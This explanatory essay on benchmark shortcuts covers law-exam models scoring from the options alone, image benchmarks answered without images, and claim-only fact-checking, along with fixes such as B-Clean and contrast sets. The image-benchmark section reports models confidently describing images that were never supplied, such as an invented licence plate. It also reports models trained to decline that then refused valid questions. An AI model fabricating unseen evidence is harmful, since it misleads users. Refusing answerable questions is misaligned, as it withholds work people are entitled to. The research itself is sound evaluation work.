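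The models might also have memorised the exam, which had been online for two years. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked a model to reproduce it. Examiners make up the wrong options, so a model can't work out their wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 did so in 6.4%, which suggests they had seen some of the exam. But they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone. This is fairly good evidence that memorisation doesn't explain these two models' options-only scores, though the check did not include GPT-5.6.

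Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the explanation either. When Ovcharov told Sonnet to reason step by step, its score with the question rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Without the question, it rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek R1 wrote long chains of reasoning and still scored about what its habit of picking certain answer letters predicted.

### Rewriting the options

If the wrong options don't look like real law, test writers can replace them with options that are. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 questions with the right answers to other questions in the same legal field, matched for type and length. Sonnet's score from the options alone fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. Its score with the question included fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%, so it could still answer most of the questions when it was able to read them.

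The blind score fell below 25% because Ovcharov chose replacement options that were similar to the question. This also made them similar to one another, so the original right answer stood out, and Sonnet apparently preferred options that seemed to belong together. Choosing replacements that resembled the right answer instead reversed the bias without removing it.

An attacker who rejected Sonnet's choice on the rewritten questions and guessed among the other three options would score 27.7%, well below the original 38.6%. Ovcharov's argument that the rewritten questions are just as exploitable as the originals, because an attacker can do the opposite of what Sonnet does, is therefore too strong. An attacker who knew to look for the odd one out might do much better, but nobody tested this.

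Having a language model write the wrong options can make a test easier to answer from the options alone, as it did with the hypotheses in the previous section. MMLU is a broad exam with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro extends it to ten, using options written by GPT-4 Turbo. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options alone, and it scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. The same model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when they prompted it without training it.

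Eltahir and colleagues pool the unchanged options from several questions into one list, and the model has to match each question to its answer. Recognising real answers helps less here, because the list contains several of them and the model must still work out which question each one answers. Pooling lowered every model's score. On the questions about long passages, the strongest model lost 3 points and the weakest lost 24.

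### Options that mean nothing on their own

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made from law exams at the University of Zurich, avoids the problem by putting numbered legal statements in the question and making the options refer to them. An option might be "i and iii", which contains no law for a model to recognise. Ovcharov tested GPT-5.6 and Sonnet on 1,655 of these questions. Both scored 22.8% when they saw only the options, and GPT-5.6 scored 80.8% when it also saw the question.

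Fan and colleagues drew the wrong options at random from all the incorrect combinations, which probably helped too. An examiner writing them by hand might include statement i in three of the four options, suggesting that it is right.

This comparison is not quite fair to the Ukrainian exam, because hiding a LEXam question also hides the legal statements, while hiding a Ukrainian question leaves them visible as options. A closer equivalent would show the LEXam statements but hide the accompanying facts or instructions. A model might then recognise which statements are good law, as GPT-5.6 seems to do with the Ukrainian options. LEXam's format stops models from answering from the options alone, but they may still be able to answer from the statements in the question without the rest of it.

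### Is answering without the question cheating?

A model that recognises a phrase from the civil code is using legal knowledge, which a law exam is supposed to measure. Students who half know a subject do something similar when they rule out options they know to be false. It would be useful to compare models with Ukrainian lawyers who see only the options, but Ovcharov had no human scores.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examines how models explain answers they give without seeing the question. The researchers gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks, ranging from school science to graduate exams. Every model did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on the school science questions. The researchers then read 180 explanations from three models, half for right answers and half for wrong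 ones.

Some explanations were poor. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models more often recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out the hidden question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model wrote that trees were the only renewable resource and aluminum the only metal, and that examiners were more likely to ask about renewable resources. It correctly chose trees.

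A model's guess at the hidden question matched the real one 83% of the time when it also chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that models can succeed by reconstructing the question. But given the options trees, oil, coal and aluminum, a model might also pick "trees" because it looks like the odd one out, and only then produce a question to fit. That question would probably still match the real one, since few questions have trees as the right answer and the other three as wrong ones.

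To check whether the explanations were informative, the researchers had GPT-5 identify from an explanation which option the model had chosen, and it was right more than 90% of the time. They also planted something odd in the options, such as a duplicate, and the models either mentioned it or changed their answer. These checks show that the explanations fit the answers, though they don't prove that the reasoning produced them. A stronger test is to change an option in response to an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation for choosing "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle was that it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", Gemini no longer chose the right answer.

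The share of questions counted as flawed depends heavily on whether correctly guessing the question from the options counts as a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options and their guess at the question is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this rule reduces the share of flawed questions from 83% to 6%. The rule is sensible for finding badly written options but too lenient for deciding whether a test requires reading the question, because a model that can guess the question doesn't need to read it.

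As with hypothesis-only scores, a high blind score doesn't show that a model ignores the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set of 820 commonsense questions, in which each pair of options appears with two questions that have different right answers. The 12 models they tested ranked in nearly the same order on this set as on the original questions, so none ranked high mainly because of cues in the options. This comparison would not reveal a weakness that all the models shared equally, but it is evidence against calling the top-ranked ones cheaters.

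GPT-5.6 uses the Ukrainian questions too. On the same 400 filtered questions, it scored 52.4% without seeing the question and about 96% with it, so seeing the question turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 43% of them.

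## Image benchmarks: answering without the image

Testers can run the same kind of check on questions about images by sending only the text. *MIRAGE*, a Stanford study from March 2026, tested four of the strongest models of the time this way: Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose six widely used benchmarks. VQA-RAD contains yes/no questions about radiology images, MicroVQA covers microscope images, and MedXpertQA-MM contains expert-level medical questions with clinical images. MMMU-Pro covers 30 academic subjects, and Video-MMMU and Video-MME contain questions about videos.

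Each model answered the questions with the images and again without them. The prompts stayed the same, so in the second run the model was still instructed, for example, to answer "based on the microscopy image" and choose exactly one option, and was not told that the image was missing.

Models often fail to point out that an image is missing. For a separate test, the researchers wrote 200 questions about images that don't exist and sent them to models without special instructions. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this behaviour a *mirage*. When asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered BYR 3342 and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

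### The mirage score

*MIRAGE* measures how much of a model's accuracy survives when the images are missing:

Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the mirage score doesn't subtract what a model would get by guessing. On yes/no questions like those in VQA-RAD, a model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67%, even though it learned nothing from the text. It would be fairer to subtract the chance score from both accuracies before dividing them. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score is 71%. Subtracting 20 points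 for chance from each accuracy lowers this to 57%, so more than half of the model's advantage over guessing didn't require the images.

The study's numbers aren't entirely consistent. It reports that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them, so every mirage score should be above 50%. But by the counts it gives for a later filtering step, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and 68.8% with them, a mirage score of 47%. The same calculation gives 49% on MedXpertQA-MM. Perhaps the counts come from a different run.

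### A text-only model that beat radiologists

*MIRAGE* also includes a more extreme demonstration on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model that can't process images, on 100,000 of the public training questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it outscored all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it probably hadn't seen the questions before this training.

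As with the hypothesis-only classifiers for sentence pairs, the result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. It reveals much less about the radiologists, who had no chance to study 100,000 sample questions and learn the patterns in how they were written.

The text-only model also wrote explanations for its answers, and the researchers couldn't tell some of them apart from the reference explanations. So an explanation that describes a shadow on the left lung doesn't prove that the model used an image of the lung.

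### Why telling a model to guess lowers its score

Benchmark designers commonly look for flawed questions by telling a model that it has no image and asking for its best guess. *MIRAGE* compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. The prompts differed only in an added instruction, which told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. GPT-5.1 scored lower with this instruction on all three benchmarks. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the instruction in 23, higher with it in five, and the same in two.

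The researchers think that a model told to guess becomes cautious and relies on what it can openly deduce from the question. If it assumes that the image is there, it may also use associations that it wouldn't offer as reasons. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest a way to make this precise. Suppose that a model without an image averages its answer over the images that would normally come with such a question:

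P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

If the model's estimate of which images go with which questions is accurate, the right-hand side is exactly P(answer | question), the best prediction anyone could make from the text. For example, the X-rays that accompany questions about a heavy smoker's chest may tend to show tumours. A model that invents a typical X-ray for that question and bases its diagnosis on it will often be right. Although this would be a bad way to treat a patient, it can produce very good results on a multiple-choice test when the model hasn't been given the image.

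The usual control can therefore understate the problem. If a designer deletes only the questions that GPT-5.1 gets right when told to guess, the benchmark will keep others that GPT-5.1 can answer when it responds as if it had an image. A score without the evidence is a lower bound on how many questions a model can answer from the text alone, so it makes sense to run both versions and use the higher score. But the comparison covers one model and one wording of the guessing instruction. That instruction also contradicts the rest of the prompt, which still asks for an answer based on the image, and that contradiction could itself have lowered the model's score.

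Some of the extra accuracy may come from familiarity with the benchmarks. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it had learned something about how the benchmark's questions and answers usually look.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside two open models. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without it, and trained simple classifiers to recognise these answers from the model's internal activations. The classifiers worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain little text to guess from. The researchers suggest that models sometimes answer from the text alone and sometimes represent an image that isn't there. If so, cleaning up the wording of questions would fix only part of the problem.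 They haven't tested this by intervening on the activations. Their label is also rough, since a model can give the same answer both times because the image supports it.

In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) replace each image with one from another question instead of removing it, because models rarely encounter blank or missing images in training and may react unpredictably to them. In one example, a model correctly answers a question about the layers of the Earth when given a diagram of a brain. They tested 23 benchmarks with a majority vote of three older open models. With the wrong image, the models still scored 26 points above chance on GQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes. They also gave the models the right image and options with a question from another item. Many benchmarks designed to prevent answering from the text could be answered from the image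 and options. Only four of the 23 needed both the image and the question. Swapping images also has a weakness, because an unrelated image may lead a model away from an answer it could have guessed.

### What training rewards

Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to how developers train these models. During training, a model receives an image and a question, and its loss is higher the less probability it gives to the correct answer. The lowest average loss it can reach is the entropy H(answer | question, image) if it uses the image, and H(answer | question) if it ignores the image. The difference is the mutual information I(answer; image | question), which measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known.

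If the answer to a yes/no question is yes 95% of the time, the entropy is about 0.29 bits, so using the image can reduce a model's average loss by at most 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if yes and no were equally likely. When the answers in the training data are this predictable, a model that ignores the images does almost as well as one that uses them. Training still favours using the images, but only weakly, so predictable answers alone don't show that models ignore them.

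Ahmed and colleagues also argue that models never learn to decline questions with a missing or wrong image because training data rarely include them. They added such examples, using black images and images from other questions, and trained ten open models to say what was wrong. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of such questions, compared with 3% to 18% afterwards. However, the trained models sometimes refused to answer when they had the right image. One model, trained four times, refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid questions, depending on the run.

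### B-Clean: deleting what models answer blind

*MIRAGE* proposes B-Clean, the filter mentioned in the previous section, as its solution. It works on an existing benchmark and a chosen group of models.

1. Run every model in the group on all the questions without the images, and without mentioning that they are missing.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models got right.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted questions, and delete whatever else it can answer.
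4. Give the models the remaining questions with the images, and compare their scores.

The researchers applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, leaving out the optional third step. About a quarter of the questions remained: 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
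|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

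On two of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first. These changes are too small to mean much. Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead of GPT-5.1 by about five questions on the filtered MMMU-Pro, and GPT-5.1 is ahead by about ten on the filtered MedXpertQA-MM.

B-Clean also deletes many questions by accident. If a benchmark has five options per question, the text gives no clues to the answer, and three models guess independently, all three will get a question wrong with probability 0.8³, or 51%. B-Clean would therefore delete about 49% of the benchmark because of lucky guesses. With four options, it would delete 58%. The real benchmarks lost about 75% of their questions, so many of their questions do seem to be answerable without the image, but far fewer than B-Clean deleted.

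On MicroVQA, the filter also removed good evidence that GPT-5.1 uses images. GPT-5.1 got about 641 questions right with images and 456 without them, so there must be at least 185 that it got right only with the image. Yet it answered only about 37 of the 240 remaining questions correctly. The filter must therefore have deleted at least 148 questions that GPT-5.1 got right only with the image, because one of the Gemini models happened to get them right without it.

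After filtering, the only questions left are those that every model got wrong without the image. A model that gives the same answers when it sees the image scores zero on them. The set also keeps questions that are too hard for all the models and any whose official answer is wrong. This probably explains much of the fall in MicroVQA scores to around the 20% expected from guessing, and those scores do not show that the models can't see the images. The researchers warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the filtering. A newer model may also find answers in the text of the remaining questions, as GPT-5.6 did on the filtered Ukrainian exam.

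### Training on the test set

B-Clean depends on what a few existing models can already do. In November 2025, Brown, Yang and colleagues proposed in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* that designers instead train a model to exploit their benchmark before they release it. The designer splits the test questions into five parts, deletes the images, trains a language model on the text and answers of four parts, and has it answer the fifth. The designer repeats this for each part, so every question is answered by a model that did not train on it. Anything the model gains from training must come from patterns that the questions share.

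Brown and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on two benchmarks with template-based questions about space and depth (CV-Bench and VSI-Bench) and two with questions written by people or language models.

| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| Video-MME | 35.3% | 41.7% |

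An ordinary blind test would have made CV-Bench look fairly safe, since guessing gives 33.3%. In its depth questions, "keyboard" is the right answer whenever it is a candidate, but an untrained model can't use that pattern. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have an answer of three or less, so a model can do well by always answering two.

Patterns that a model can learn only from a benchmark's answers are still a flaw in the benchmark, because developers often train on similar data. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions by the same procedure as VSI-Bench, using different videos, and trained a video model on them. Its score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. Judged by the first gain alone, the model would seem to have become much better at understanding space, but its score rose nearly as much without the video.

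The method also gives each question a bias score, the probability that the trained model assigned to the correct answer. To clean VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues repeatedly deleted a batch of the most biased questions and recalculated the scores, because deleting questions changes the patterns in the rest. For this they used a simpler classifier that shows which features of a question it relies on. On the cleaned version, the video model's blind score after training fell from 44.7% to 32.0%. Its score with video also fell, to 48.7%, but the gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.6 points.

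Using probabilities should reduce the effect of lucky guesses. If a model gives four options equal probability, the right one gets 25%, and this method treats the question as harmless, while B-Clean would delete it whenever the model happened to pick correctly. But a 7-billion-parameter model has less general knowledge than a frontier model, so this method will miss some questions that can be answered without the image. Designers therefore have good reason to use both methods.

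### The MedQA-MM audit

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) audited 7,706 medical questions with images from six sources, including MedXpertQA-MM and the image quizzes of two medical journals. It tested 13 configurations of open models from Google's MedGemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, as well as three versions of GPT-5.4, withholding different parts of each question. Guessing would answer 22.1% of the questions correctly.

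| What the model received | Open models (average) | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 52.3% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 32.1% |

The open models kept 86% of their accuracy without the image, and GPT-5.4 kept 84%. The open models' average is a little puzzling, because the 13 listed individually in the appendix average only 52.4% with all inputs and 46.5% without the image. Those 13 keep about the same share of their accuracy, 89%.

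Adding the image raised GPT-5.4's score by 12 points when the model also had the question, and by 20 points when it had only the options. Some of the information must then be in both the image and the question, as when the question describes a symptom that points to the same diagnosis as the scan. The 12-point drop without the image may therefore understate how much GPT-5.4 uses it.

Wang and colleagues also trained a text-only model on questions of this kind. It correctly answered 53.8% of the questions held out from its training. On the held-out questions from AMBOSS, a study resource for medical students, it got 87.8% right, compared with 17% for guessing.

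They then tested whether models still use cues in the options when they have the image. In 306 questions where the right option stood out by its length or detail, they had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two of the wrong options without making them correct. Across 17 configurations, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points. Models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, so a general increase in difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. The pattern fits a preference for long answers, though the added detail may also have made the wrong options more plausible. GPT-5.4 itself lost only 1.8 points, which could be chance.

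Some shortcuts are inside the image. Medical images often have an arrow or circle that marks the abnormality, and a model may rely on the mark instead of finding the abnormality itself. When Wang and colleagues erased such marks from 200 images, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 3.6 points and GPT-5.4's barely fell. A text-only test can't detect this shortcut because it removes the whole image, including the marks.

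Finally, they filtered and repaired questions from three of the sources to make a 1,000-question benchmark, also called MedQA-MM. Without the image, models score 5.2% on it, far below the roughly 20% expected from guessing. This is because the selection, like the filter on the Ukrainian exam, favoured questions whose text leads models to a wrong answer. On a five-option question, ruling out the text-only model's choice and guessing among the other four would give the right answer about 24% of the time. Models given the image, question and options do hardly better, at 26.6%.

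The models do slightly better, at 28.5%, when they get the image and options without the question. To find out why, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 review 300 wrong answers, and it judged that the question's text had misled the model in 32 of them. In a separate set of 70 errors, medical experts attributed 29 mainly to faults in the question or the data. Selecting questions that models get wrong tends to select faulty questions too. Wang and colleagues call the benchmark "shortcut-mitigated" and say that clinicians still need to check it.

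### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all four models in the Stanford study, but newer ones can still answer many questions without the images. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra and microscope images. The designers had already removed or rewritten questions that could be answered from the text. The models averaged 35.5% with the images and 21.0% without them, a mirage score of 59%. When an image was missing, the models mentioned this in only 9.2% of their answers. However, they were prompted to answer, so a model might have noticed that the image was missing and guessed anyway.

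How much the image matters varies a lot between benchmarks. In *HumanVQA* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 93.5% to 55.2% without the image, and GPT-6 Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. Scores for the models in that study ranged from 57% to 94% with the image and from 49% to 60% without it, so most of the difference between strong and weak models came from how they used the image. Ahmed and colleagues found that the image's effect varied even more when they tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten kinds of questions. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM, compared with 17 to 40 points for the models in the Stanford study. On DocVQA, where the answer is usually printed in a scanned document, adding the image raised accuracy by 77 points.

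## Fact-checking: the same claim with opposite evidence

Automated fact-checking closely resembles natural language inference, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and a source text in place of the premise. The best-known dataset, FEVER (2018), contains 185,445 claims that people wrote for it. A model gets a claim and some sentences from Wikipedia, and must decide whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or don't give enough information.

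In fact-checking, the verdict on a claim should depend on the evidence sentences the model is given. For example, a passage about the UK supports the claim that the legal drinking age is 18, while a passage about the US contradicts it. But models could often predict the verdicts in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, without seeing any evidence.

### Why the claim alone was enough

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It classified 61.7% of claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the most common label. NSMN, the leading system that used the evidence at the time, scored only about eight points higher.

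To find out why, they ranked the two-word phrases in the claims by how much each one gives away:

LMI(phrase, label) = P(phrase, label) × log[P(label | phrase) / P(label)]

The first factor favours common phrases and the second favours phrases that strongly predict a label. Most of the top-ranked phrases for refuted claims were negative. In the training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" were refuted, as were 87% of those containing "refused to" and 90% of those containing "yet to". FEVER's writers made false claims by altering true ones, and adding a negative phrase is an easy way to do that.

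A claim-only model might also identify a false claim using knowledge from pretraining. Schuster and colleagues checked this by training a simpler claim-only model twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, so knowledge stored in the learned representations added only about three points. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so such knowledge may account for more of its score.

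Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, tried to avoid the problem by using yes/no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Workers turned "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" into "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild", keeping as many words as possible, so nobody had to invent false claims. The most common phrases in these claims, such as "the same", reveal little about the verdict. But real claims can also reveal the verdict, and Thorne and colleagues point out that on MultiFC, a collection from fact-checking websites, models that see only the claim can beat models that also see evidence.

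### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues then built a test on which the claim alone is useless. They started with a claim and its evidence, and wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence by hand. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four items. One group starts from the false claim that the basketball player Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers:

| | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
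|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | Refutes (original item) | Supports |
| Claim: "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | Supports | Refutes |

Each claim appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. The phrase "did not" therefore no longer predicts the label, and a model that sees only the claim or only the evidence can do no better than 50% accuracy. Knowing about Magic Johnson doesn't help either, because the second column contradicts the facts.

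The full set has 956 items, from 239 original pairs. Schuster and colleagues left out the "not enough information" label because items with that label are easy to make. Two people relabelled 285 of the items and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time.

NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary FEVER items with these two labels to 58.7% on the new ones. BERT, this time given the evidence, fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

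The paper is unclear about which items NSMN's 58.7% covers. Its introduction gives the figure for the symmetric set, while its results table gives it for the "generated" pairs. The difference matters because Schuster and colleagues chose only original pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly. A model that ignores the evidence and gets the original pair right must get the same claim wrong when the evidence changes, and it will get one of the two pairs with the new claim right. It would score 50% on all four pairs but only 33% on the three new ones. If 58.7% covers only the new pairs, NSMN was using the evidence a good deal more than a comparison with 50% suggests.

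Later results were less dramatic. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) used a larger released version of the set, with 1,420 items. After training only on FEVER, BERT scored 74.8% and RoBERTa 78.3%. By the pair arithmetic in the first section, RoBERTa must have been right with both pieces of evidence for at least 57% of the claims.

The design also allows an easy shortcut that does use the evidence. In another group, one claim describes Tim Roth as an English actor and the other as an American actor. The two pieces of evidence differ in the same way, except that they describe him as an actor and director. A model can get all four items right by checking whether the same nationality appears in the claim and the evidence. A high score therefore shows that a model used the evidence, but not that it could follow a more complicated passage.

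### Evidence that really changed

Magic Johnson's career with the Giants is fictional, but real evidence can change too. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won the tournament in July 2019. A fact-checking system that reads her Wikipedia page should change its verdict when the page is updated.

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) builds a test, the VitaminC dataset, from more than 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact, along with some synthetic revisions. The texts before and after a revision are nearly identical, but a claim can agree with one and not the other, so a model has to notice a small change to judge the claim correctly against both.

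Wikipedia revisions can supply far more items than Schuster and colleagues could write by hand, and Wikipedia editors wrote most of the evidence. However, a model may have seen either version in training, so what it memorized could match the older text, the newer text or neither.

A claim can also have both supporting and refuting evidence at the same time. In the dataset of search questions, 15% of claims were supported by one section of Wikipedia and refuted by another, usually because the answer depended on place or time, as with the drinking age.

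### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues applied the same idea to ten datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension and questions about images. They recommend that a dataset's designers also write its contrast sets, because they know best what the dataset is supposed to measure. The writers should not look at a model's answers while editing, or they will end up testing that model's particular weaknesses. For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took roughly 17 to 50 hours.

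There is some evidence that expert editors make a harder test. Gardner and colleagues made their own edits to film reviews that crowd workers had edited for an earlier study, changing positive reviews to negative and negative ones to positive. BERT's accuracy was about 5 points lower on the crowd workers' versions than on the original reviews, and 10 points lower on the experts' versions.

Their main measure is *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every member right, including the original item. With two members per set, this is pair accuracy. The table shows six of the ten datasets, each with a model that was at or near the best of its time. Some scores include partial credit.

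| Dataset | What the editors changed | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | The review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | Mostly the passages | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | Mostly the question | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref (working out who a passage refers to) | The question or the passage | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
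| Perspectrum (is an argument for or against a claim?) | The claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| NLVR2 (is a sentence true of two images?) | The sentence or an image | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

Consistency is a stricter measure for larger sets, so its scores are not comparable across datasets. For example, NLVR2 has about two edits for each original item, while IMDb has one.

To check whether the edited items were just harder, members of the team answered at least 100 original items and their edited versions from each of four datasets, leaving out items they had edited themselves. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on Perspectrum and 3.0 on ROPES, much less than the models' scores did. On Quoref, the team's scores fell by 6.8 points, nearly half of the model's drop, so greater difficulty may explain part of that drop.

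### Only edits to the evidence test whether a model uses it

The second column of the table matters for testing whether a model uses its evidence. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, about three quarters changed the question, for example by replacing "shortest" with "longest" or adding a step of reasoning. These edits test whether the model reads the question carefully. A model that ignores the passage can still get both versions right if it remembers both answers or can guess each answer from the wording of its question, but it can't get both right when only the passage changes.

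The clearest demonstration is *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), which had crowd workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, the natural language inference dataset. Some workers rewrote only the premise, once to fit each of the other two labels, and others rewrote only the hypothesis. For example, the premise "An Indian man standing on the bank of a river" leaves open whether the hypothesis "He is fishing" is true, but the workers judged that a premise with "standing with only a camera" contradicts it.

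Kaushik and colleagues then tested two models trained on the original SNLI data, one of which never saw the premise.

| Test items | Hypothesis only | BERT with both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0% | 90.4% |
| Premise rewritten | 15.4% | 54.3% |
| Hypothesis rewritten | 53.2% | 74.3% |
| Both kinds of edit together | 34.3% | 64.3% |

The hypothesis-only model's 15.4% is almost exactly the score we should expect. The model gives the same answer whatever the premise, but each new premise changes the correct label. When the model is right about an original item, it must therefore be wrong about both new versions. When it is wrong about the original, which happens 31% of the time, it is right about exactly one of the two. It should therefore score half of 31%, or 15.5%.

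On the rewritten hypotheses, the same model scored 53.2%, well above the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label. The workers who rewrote hypotheses had apparently left some of the same cues as the original writers. If Kaushik and colleagues had reported only the combined figure of 34.3%, the edited test would have seemed impossible to solve without the premise, even though the hypotheses in half of it contained clues to the labels.

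BERT scored 54.3% on the rewritten premises, far above 15.4%, so it clearly used the premise on many items. Its score is also far below 90.4%, though some of the drop may come from debatable labels. For example, a new premise in which a woman is "reading something about scissors" is labeled as contradicting the hypothesis that she "uses a tool", but she could be using a pen while she reads.

### Training on edited pairs

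Kaushik and colleagues also wanted to train models on the edited items. They use the term *counterfactually augmented data* for original examples combined with versions that people have minimally edited to change the label. A cue like "sleeping" in a hypothesis stops being useful in training if the same hypothesis appears with three premises and three different labels.

Kaushik and colleagues trained one BERT model on 8,300 original pairs and another on the same number of pairs, about four fifths of them edited. The second model scored higher on rewritten premises (64.6% against 44.6%) and slightly lower on original items (73.5% against 77.8%). They also trained classifiers to tell edited sentence pairs from original ones. These did little or no better than always guessing "edited", which suggests that a model could not easily learn to recognise edited examples and treat them differently.

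Thorne and Vlachos similarly gave FEVER-trained models extra training on about 700 symmetric items. RoBERTa's accuracy on the remaining symmetric items rose from 78.3% to 91.0%, while its accuracy on FEVER fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the fall to the symmetric items never having the label "not enough information", which made the model worse at using that label correctly. The fall therefore may not mean that the lost points had come from cues in the claims. When they penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for FEVER, RoBERTa scored 85.1% on FEVER and 89.6% on the symmetric items.

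### Taking the evidence away, round by round

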